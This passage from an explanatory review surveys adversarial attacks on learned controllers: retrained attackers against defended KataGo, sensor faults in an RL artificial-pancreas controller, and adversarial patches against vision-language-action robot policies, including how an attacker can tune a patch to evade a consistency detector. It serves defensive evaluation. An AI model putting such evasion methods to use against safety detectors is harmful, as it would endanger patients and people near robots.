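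The first two defences largely stopped the attackers they had trained against. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers, which could query the defended program's network but not see its weights. In the table, "visits" measures how much the program searches before each move. A GPU-day is one day of computing on a V100 graphics processor, and the totals include training any earlier attacker that the new one started from.

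| Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's training, GPU-days | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 2,223 | 97% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | 512 | 1,865 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 3,671 | 75% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 3,671 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | 512 | 1,401 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | 4,096 | 7,337 | 59% |
| Nine rounds | 65,536 | 7,337 | 42% |
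| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 2,632 | 78% |

At 4,096 visits, the attacks found against the first two defences took longer to train and won less often. Training took 65 per cent longer against the hand-written positions and more than three times as long against the nine-round program. The gain disappeared when the nine-round program searched less. At 256 visits, a new attacker won more than 60 per cent of games after about 500 GPU-days of training, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended program.

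The totals also overstate the compute needed by an attacker who can build on earlier work. The attacker that beat the May 2024 version started from one already trained for 3,378 GPU-days and needed only 293 more. The attack on the vision transformer needed about 409 GPU-days beyond those used to train the original attacker.

Most of the new attackers used variations of the cyclic attack that differed in ways people barely notice. One attacker instead led KataGo to give away two stones that it could not win back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

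Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks do not cause the weakness, but leave open whether a much deeper transformer would remove it. They suspect that playing only against copies of itself leaves a program with blind spots. Because each fixed attack took little computing power to defend against, they think that training on a large enough variety of attacks might still work. Producing that variety is difficult, since the attacker's side used 18 times as much computing power as the defender's over the nine rounds.

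*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) later combined the two kinds of network by alternating convolutional and transformer layers. The original attack's success rate fell from 70 to 24 per cent, and the mixed network also won more ordinary games than a purely convolutional one. But the test used 24 games from the original attacker, so, like the "old attack" column of the tank table, it doesn't show how a retrained attacker would do.

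### An artificial pancreas with faulty sensors

An artificial pancreas reads a patient's glucose level from a sensor and decides how much insulin a pump should deliver. In *On the Security of RL–Based Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Chang, Krish and Rahmati (2026) updated a 2024 workshop study that tested RL4BG, a learned controller of this kind. They chose malfunctions that could arise naturally or through tampering, rather than searching for the most harmful reading at each moment. One class represents the worst sensor failures, in which the controller loses its source of information, and the other covers subtle, long-lasting errors.

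Researchers found a medical controller vulnerable to abnormal sensor inputs in safety-critical conditions, and concluded that such controllers need training against attacks. Testing realistic faults matters because an attacker needs little skill to imitate a harmful failure that a sensor can produce by itself, and that failure puts the patient at risk even if nobody attacks. But a controller that survived every natural fault could still fail against falsifications chosen to exploit it.

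A test of such a system also needs a careful definition of harm, because severe low blood sugar can be dangerous within hours, whereas moderately high blood sugar usually causes harm over years.

### Robot policies that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. They typically learn from recorded demonstrations instead of rewards, but an attacker can still deceive them by manipulating what they observe, as with reinforcement learning controllers. The usual attack places a specially computed pattern, called a patch, in the camera's view.

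*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a patch attack that requires no knowledge of the model's architecture, and a defence that retrains the image-processing part of the model on attacked images. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this defence against old patches and against patches optimised for the defended model.

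They also tried to avoid repeating the retraining for every new task. Their method averages the weight changes from retraining on two other groups of tasks and adds that average to the new policy's weights. The two sets of changes were almost at right angles, so averaging them reduced the length from 10.6 to 7.8 units. Scaling the average back up to 10.6 worked much better than using it unscaled.

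The table shows success rates in simulation with patches in both of the robot's camera views. "Goal" and "Long" are two groups of ten tasks each, and every figure comes from 500 attempts.

| Tasks | Defence | No attack | Old patches | Re-optimised patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | None | 97.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Goal | Retrained for these tasks | 96.4% | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| Goal | Transferred from other tasks | 97.2% | 95.4% | 81.2% |
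| Long | None | 93.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Long | Retrained for these tasks | 92.6% | 85.2% | 43.8% |
| Long | Transferred from other tasks | 92.4% | 79.4% | 46.6% |

On the Long tasks, the retrained policy looks almost fully protected when tested against old patches, but it fails more than half the time once the attacker adapts. It still does far better than the undefended policy. Each attacker had 50,000 optimisation steps, so the table doesn't show what a longer search would achieve.

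Changing the type of attack can matter even more. On an older model, Xu and colleagues' defence raised success on the Goal tasks from zero to 60.4 per cent against their own patches, but only to 2.8 per cent against patches that disrupt the model's attention, the mechanism that weights different parts of the image. With SARF, a defence that corrects the model's attention, success reached 74.6 per cent against Xu and colleagues' patches and 73.0 per cent against the attention attack. But SARF and the attention attack come from the same earlier paper, so SARF's result against that attack is less surprising than its result against Xu and colleagues' patches.

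Zhang and colleagues also ran 100 trials per condition on each of four tasks with a real robot arm. Printed patches reduced the average success rate from 68.0 to 20.3 per cent. Retraining for the task raised it to 48.5 per cent, and the transferred defence to 45.8 per cent.

A different approach checks the camera against the robot's joint sensors. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, noticed that patches which work across many tasks distort the model's picture of the robot itself. Their detector uses the joint angles, the robot's dimensions and the camera's position to work out where the arm should appear. It then examines the model's internal image features to find where the model "sees" an arm, and computes

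D = √( Σ πₖ dₖ² ),

where πₖ is the share of the arm-like evidence at image location k, and dₖ is the distance from there to the expected position of the arm. If 90 per cent of the evidence is in the right place and 10 per cent is 100 pixels away, D is about 32 pixels. When D is too large, the software masks the parts of the image that contribute most to the mismatch.

In simulation with the OpenVLA model, attacks cut the undefended policy's success rate to at most 10 per cent. The defence raised it to between 40 and 75 per cent, depending on the attack and tasks. When there was no attack, the defence changed performance by no more than three percentage points. A real robot succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an attack, 5 of 20 with a patch, and 16 of 20 with the patch and the defence.

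Wang and colleagues then let the attacker include D in the patch's objective and varied its weight. At a low weight the patch remained harmful but detectable, while at a high weight it became harder to detect but did little more harm than random noise. These results give a curve of damage against risk of detection, but only for one type of patch, one model and one group of tasks. The success rates in the previous paragraph come from patches optimised without accounting for the defence.

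The detector also depends on joint readings that the attacker cannot falsify. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attack could distort the model's representation of an object without affecting its representation of the robot.

Simpler image processing gives less protection. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) found that neither compressing nor blurring the images was enough to stop its patches. Wang and colleagues describe a more complex, certified defence, CertVLA, that repeatedly masks parts of the image and checks whether the resulting actions agree. It has to run the large model many times for each decision, which is a serious drawback for a robot that must react quickly.

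### What a test report should state

A report should give the compute an attack requires in more than one unit, as the Go results show. The attacker's training rose from 2,223 GPU-days against the undefended KataGo to 3,671 against the May 2024 version with hand-written positions. As a share of KataGo's own training, however, it fell from 10 to 9 per cent, because KataGo's training had nearly doubled. Judged by that share alone, the defence would appear to have made attacks slightly easier. Readers also need to know how much extra effort an attacker who starts from published work would need, how many attempts were made, and how the failed ones ended.

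An evaluation should report how much a defence reduces normal performance as well as how much harder it makes an attack. After nine rounds of defensive training, KataGo lost 66 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits to the undefended version it had started from. When there was no attack, the transferred defence barely reduced the performance of the robot policies in the table above, but it lowered another model's (π₀) success on the Long tasks from 81.0 to 75.8 per cent.

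A plant's defences need to be tested together, because the same attack may defeat more than one of them. Suppose a detector and a safety filter each stop 90 per cent of attacks in separate tests. Only 1 per cent of attacks would get past both if their failures were independent, but 10 per cent would if both failed against the same attacks, such as a slow drift in the readings. An attacker who knew this would use only those attacks, and would then succeed much more often than 10 per cent of the time.

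Defences can also interfere with normal control when an attack triggers them. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), software agents repeatedly revised attacks and defences for a simulated humanoid robot. Without an attack, the robot always reached its goal, with or without the defences. Thirty of 40 attacks stopped the undefended robot, and when such attacks were combined with defences, it reached its goal in only 11 of 90 episodes. Another 30 episodes combined defences with attacks that had not stopped the undefended robot, but it reached its goal in only 14 of them. The defences may therefore have caused some of the failures, which testing the attacks or defences alone would not have revealed.
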